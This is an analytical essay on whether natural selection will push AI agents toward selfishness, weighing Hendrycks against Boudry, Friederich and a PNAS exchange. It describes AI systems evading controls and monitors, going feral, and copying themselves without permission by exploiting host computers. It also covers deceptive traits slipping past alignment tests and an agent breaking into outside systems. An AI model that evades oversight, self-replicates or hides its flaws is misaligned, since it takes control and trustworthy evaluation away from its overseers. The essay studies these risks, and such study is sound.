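Breeding by people is usually called artificial selection, to distinguish it from natural selection. Hendrycks explains in his appendix why he doesn't use this distinction. He grants that artificial selection can be powerful when there is a single agent that faces no competitive pressure and isn't yet part of people's lives, but he expects real conditions to be less favorable. Concealment and more selfish rivals are problems, and training can also encourage the traits developers want to remove. Once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to select against any of its traits, just as it is too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

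Hendrycks argues that the people nominally in control of selection are often "compelled to compromise and act on behalf of competitive forces". They mostly select what serves their short-term interest and keeps them competitive, which is seldom what would improve safety most. He writes that breeding an AI to be more competitive is "easily interpreted as natural selection", and adds that Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in artificial selection within biology.

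With this concession, Hendrycks explains most AI development by incentives, though he calls it natural selection. A manager who picks the agent that will keep the company in business wants the company to survive, knows the alternatives and acts accordingly. The manager is responding to an incentive, and calling that natural selection adds no further cause. If a new law made the safer agent more profitable, the same manager would choose that agent instead.

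### A shift in meaning

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift" from natural selection in the minimal sense to blind selection. He bases his expectation that natural selection produces selfish creatures on wild organisms, where selection is blind. One could argue in the same way that tea drinkers are in danger because tea is a drug and drugs ruin lives. Boudry and Friederich don't mind counting breeding as natural selection, as long as the term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

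Their main counterexample is the dog. Dogs vary in temperament, pups take after their parents, and some dogs have more pups than others, so all three conditions hold. Yet people have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. People often kill a dog that attacks humans, or at least keep it from breeding, so aggression toward people lowers a dog's fitness.

Biologists most often call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats meet this definition only partly, because the great majority choose their own mates. AI models meet it easily. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed with other models in the wild.

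Domestication comes in degrees, and so does Darwinian evolution. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a *Darwinian space*. Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals with many small inherited differences are paradigm cases and lie near one corner. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply at different rates but produce no new variants. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension for AI is how much foresight goes into making and choosing the variants.

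That seems right, although knowing a population's place in the space isn't enough to predict which traits it will evolve. We also have to know what the breeder wants, because a breeder with perfect foresight could aim for a vicious dog.

The contrast between domestication and blind selection also leaves out a middle case, which Boudry and Friederich mention but make little use of. Before turning to natural selection in *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin discussed "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed without meaning to by favoring certain animals. Much of AI selection looks like this. Someone who switches chatbots wants a better assistant today and has no view about what future models should be like. Users could promote sycophancy this way even if most would reject it when asked. But they still choose what they like, so an agent gains nothing by harming them in ways they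 can see.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

Hendrycks has a good reply. What people want may not matter if competition leads each of them to act in ways that together produce a result they would all reject. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce such results, even though they don't count market competition as blind evolution.

Suppose ten developers each run a safety check. Dropping it saves a developer $3 million a year but adds to a shared risk, which costs each of the ten $1 million a year in expected losses. Any developer that drops the check comes out $2 million ahead, whatever the others do. If all ten drop it, each saves $3 million and loses $10 million, so each ends up with a result that none of them wanted, $7 million a year worse off than if they had all kept the check.

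As in the wartime example, nothing here evolves, and the ten developers would get the same result if they chose only once, with full knowledge of the consequences. The situation is a *collective action problem*, like the prisoner's dilemma but with ten parties. A tax of more than $2 million a year on dropping the check would make all ten keep it, and so would an agreement they could enforce.

The problem exists before any developer fails, but selection can make it worse, as it did for the firms that refused loose agents on principle. A developer that keeps the check while the other nine drop it falls $3 million a year behind each of them and may eventually go out of business.

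The reply also supports only part of Hendrycks's conclusion. It explains how competition could produce agents that are too risky for everybody, because each developer gains from taking the risk. But no developer gains from its own agent's disobedience, so competition would spread disobedience only if it came with something that developers or their customers want.

### Strong selection can go either way

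Hendrycks believes that once the three conditions hold, people can dispute only how strong selection will be. He argues that anyone who thinks natural selection will be negligible has to show either that it won't occur or that slow adaptation, a lack of variety and little competition will keep it weak.

Another option is to accept that selection will be strong but expect it to favor obedience. Speed, variety and competition determine how quickly a population changes, not the direction of the change. If dogs bred faster, had more varied litters and came from breeders who competed harder to sell to families with children, they would become gentle sooner. In the hundred-firm example, a fine that swapped the growth rates of the two kinds of firm reversed the trend without changing the strength of selection.

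*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with real models. In each simulated market, 20 agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

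In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. In a third, neutral version, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of other randomly chosen agents. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
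|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Agents in the two markets faced about the same financial pressure at first. With these figures, the average agent lost about 215 units in the first round where mistakes cost money, and about 209 where tokens did. The model and the method of copying were also the same. Yet the market that charged for mistakes produced careful agents, while the one that charged for tokens produced agents that were nearly always wrong. The changes in the neutral version weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that rewording alone may have made the prompts favor more careful work. If so, the charge for tokens overcame that tendency.

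Other results from the experiment support Hendrycks's argument. The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory, so none of them could have been scheming. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the rule either. Accuracy collapsed even though the market never penalized it. Claude gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also caused mistakes. Some late prompts included "You are a silent calculator" or "Do not write a single word". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82.

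A harmful trait can therefore spread because it accompanies an advantageous one, and disobedience might spread this way. Suppose every ten points of extra capability bring two points of disobedience. Customers will choose the more capable, less obedient agents as long as they would give up less than five points of capability to avoid one point of disobedience. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether capability and disobedience go together at all.

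But the experiment doesn't show that selection was needed. An owner who knew that wrong answers paid as well as right ones, and that tokens cost money, would have written "no working" into the prompt from the start. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that such agents seem less likely to succeed where customers check the answers, but that in some fields customers can't or don't.

Safety tests can go wrong in the same way as the developer's test that missed concealed flaws, because the people running them want good models but can select only on what they measure. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates populations of AI models in which each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value, meaning its actual effect. Under some selection methods, repeated testing can cause deceptive beliefs to become fixed in the population.

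### Fitness convergence

The most purely Darwinian step in the 2023 paper is *fitness convergence*, the idea that agents with different origins will come to share the traits that help them spread. Hendrycks bases it on convergent evolution in biology, where eyes, teeth and camouflage have each evolved independently on different branches of life. Because the claim is about selection, it would fail if everyone chose an agent once and the population had no history, but it can hold even when nobody wants the outcome. It doesn't require the agents to have plans or even goals, so it assumes less about them than instrumental convergence does.

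But what a population converges on depends on its surroundings. Eyes have evolved repeatedly where there is light, while fish in dark caves often lose theirs. Under human breeders, sheep, cattle and dogs have all converged on being tamer than their wild ancestors. Hendrycks's list of traits on which AIs might converge starts with being useful to the user, then includes merely *appearing* useful. Which trait spreads further depends on how well users can tell the two apart.

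In the appendix, he replaces the older picture of a power-seeking AI with one of agents that improve their fitness, so that they use more energy or their information takes up more "space-time volume". This volume measures how much of something there is and how long it lasts, so a card game that came free with a billion computers would score very high.

Even in Harris's mathematical model, where average fitness climbs toward a maximum, people decide what counts as fit, except where they are deceived. The principle of fitness convergence is sound, but to conclude that agents will be selfish, Hendrycks also has to show that the environment rewards selfishness.

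### Breeders and ecosystems

In PNAS in April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI", which they define, in the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. Boudry points out that these are essentially what he and Friederich call domestication and blind selection. He also notes that Hendrycks claims AIs are already evolving in the Darwinian way, while the three researchers claim only that developers are getting dangerously close.

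One example from Müller and colleagues is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that improve themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version can do anything interesting. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that success depends largely on two sets of coding problems that people chose, so people still decide which agents reproduce. He is right that people set the criterion, but the system produces new variants without an engineer designing each one, so it is a breeder scenario with most of the work automated.

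Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding will keep AI safe. They argue that farmers select animals and crops for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as fur color or the taste of milk, while AI developers select for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control.

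Neither side's example is very good. Breeders have long selected dogs for obedience, and obedience affects control. Chess programs can only play chess, so their record is weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet. Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate. But a more intelligent agent would be harder to stop if it acquired such a wish some other way, and that is reason enough to worry about the shrinking gap. This worry doesn't depend on evolution, because the gap would shrink just as much if one developer built one very intelligent system.

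The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues write that even if a developer selects for docility, later users may select for engagement, skill in attacks or the ability to evade filters. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares this kind of selection to the Middle Ages, when thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped their crops and breeds with no central plan. He thinks these varied aims make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type.

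That works when selectors' aims differ, but nearly all selectors share some aims. For example, almost every buyer prefers a cheaper agent, and the token market showed how charging for length can affect accuracy. When many selectors want the same trait, they can push a whole population toward it and whatever accompanies it.

### Antibiotics for AI

In the PNAS paper's strongest evolutionary argument, Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control evolvable AI to favor the ability to get around the controls, unless the controls are "100% efficient". Antibiotics have a similar effect on bacteria, killing most of them while the resistant ones survive and multiply. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that the researchers want centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and that this control must be "absolute and complete".

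Suppose a million copies of an agent are loose on the internet, and 100 of them have a change that makes them hard to detect. In each round, defenders delete 99 percent of the ordinary copies and 50 percent of the hidden ones, and each survivor then makes two more copies of itself. After three rounds, only about 365 copies remain, but about 338 of them are hidden. The hidden copies increase by half in each round, so within about 20 more rounds there will be a million of them.

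If the survivors couldn't multiply, the 100 hidden copies would fall to about 12 in the same three rounds and soon disappear. A safety test in a developer's laboratory raises the share of concealed flaws among the flawed models that are left, but unlike bacteria that survive an antibiotic, those models don't reproduce by themselves.

The example also shows that control needn't be perfect. Each surviving copy becomes three, so the hidden copies decline whenever defenders delete more than two thirds of them per round. Defenders have to delete enough copies to make even the best-hidden variant decline, including any that arise later. That may be hard, but it is a lower standard than deleting every copy.

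Boudry accepts the argument for agents that go *feral*, meaning that they escape human control and reproduce on their own. He thinks this will probably happen at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges as an exception that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals were no match for humans, whereas tame AIs would help defend against feral ones. That reply depends on the tame AIs being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

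Domesticated populations sometimes go feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how this happens in animals and plants, describes domestication as "not always a one-way process", though it can leave organisms poorly equipped for life in the wild. An escaped AI agent would also have handicaps, because it would need computers, electricity and usually somebody's money.

### The July replies

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called Müller and colleagues' view of how near it is "overstated". They reply that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AIs by their behavior instead of their inner workings, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

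They are right that tests can miss rare failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. An agent that then performs a million tasks a day will fail about ten times a day. Boudry answers, as he did about opacity, that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a dangerous dog can hurt only a limited number of people. The danger doesn't come from evolution, though, because a badly tested product could fail in this way even if it had no ancestors or rivals.

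Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection against grave harm. They think regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, and they cite Hendrycks as an expert who shares their intuition. Boudry objects that caution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution where people rejected nuclear power. The principle could justify strict rules on self-copying agents even if the risk is small, and Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing them. But it doesn't make the evolutionary prediction any more likely, and shared intuitions are weak evidence about who controls the copying.

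### When nobody decides what gets copied

Premise 7 would become a premise about selection if agents made copies with inherited differences and some kinds of copies became more common without a person choosing them. Human incentives would then explain little, and the behavior of wild organisms would be a much better guide to how agents behave.

Loss of human control would not by itself leave AI evolution to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that a very intelligent AI could plan its own successors, so its evolution would be no more blind than our breeding of dogs. The outcome would then depend on that AI's goals. This is a serious gap in Hendrycks's reasoning, because he moves straight from the failure of human choice to natural selection. His best answer would be that competition among many AIs might constrain them as much as it constrains companies, which can plan ahead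 but still have to respond to their rivals.

A letter that followed in PNAS offers a way to check how close any system has come. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" and list five properties to assess. There is some evidence for each:

| Property | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents create new copies or instances on their own | Müller and colleagues cite models that copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in host computers |
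| Changes persist and can be inherited | Developers reuse models and data, and traits can pass on unnoticed |
| Something produces new variants | Rana and Singh cite an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory as it runs |
| Some variants do better than others | Benchmarks, users' ratings and sales favor some agents, but people set the tests and do the buying |
| Agents can reach outside systems | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |

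Nobody in the PNAS exchange points to a single population in which agents copy themselves with differences, those differences are inherited, and some lines outlast others without a person choosing which. Müller and colleagues say the self-copying "is not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Agents that made only exact copies of themselves wouldn't evolve, just as most computer viruses don't.

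Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and require that people be able to revoke every variant. They list market performance as a selection pressure, so an ordinary product line could score highly on their list while remaining fully under human control. The lineage records would still be valuable because they would show which variants spread and who approved each copy, which is the evidence needed to tell selection from incentives.

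### Verdict on the seventh premise

Competition limits what people can choose and can lead them to results that none of them wants. Incentives are enough to explain this, because it happens even among developers who choose only once and know the consequences. Selection makes the problem worse by removing developers who refuse to go along.

The further claim, that natural selection therefore dominates AI development, is true only in the minimal sense, in which natural selection also dominates dog breeding. Nothing documented so far supports the claim in the blind sense, which Hendrycks needs for his prediction of selfishness. That would change if agents began to multiply and vary beyond anyone's control. Until then, the traits that spread will depend mainly on what developers, deployers and users reward, what they fail to notice, and what comes along with the things they want.
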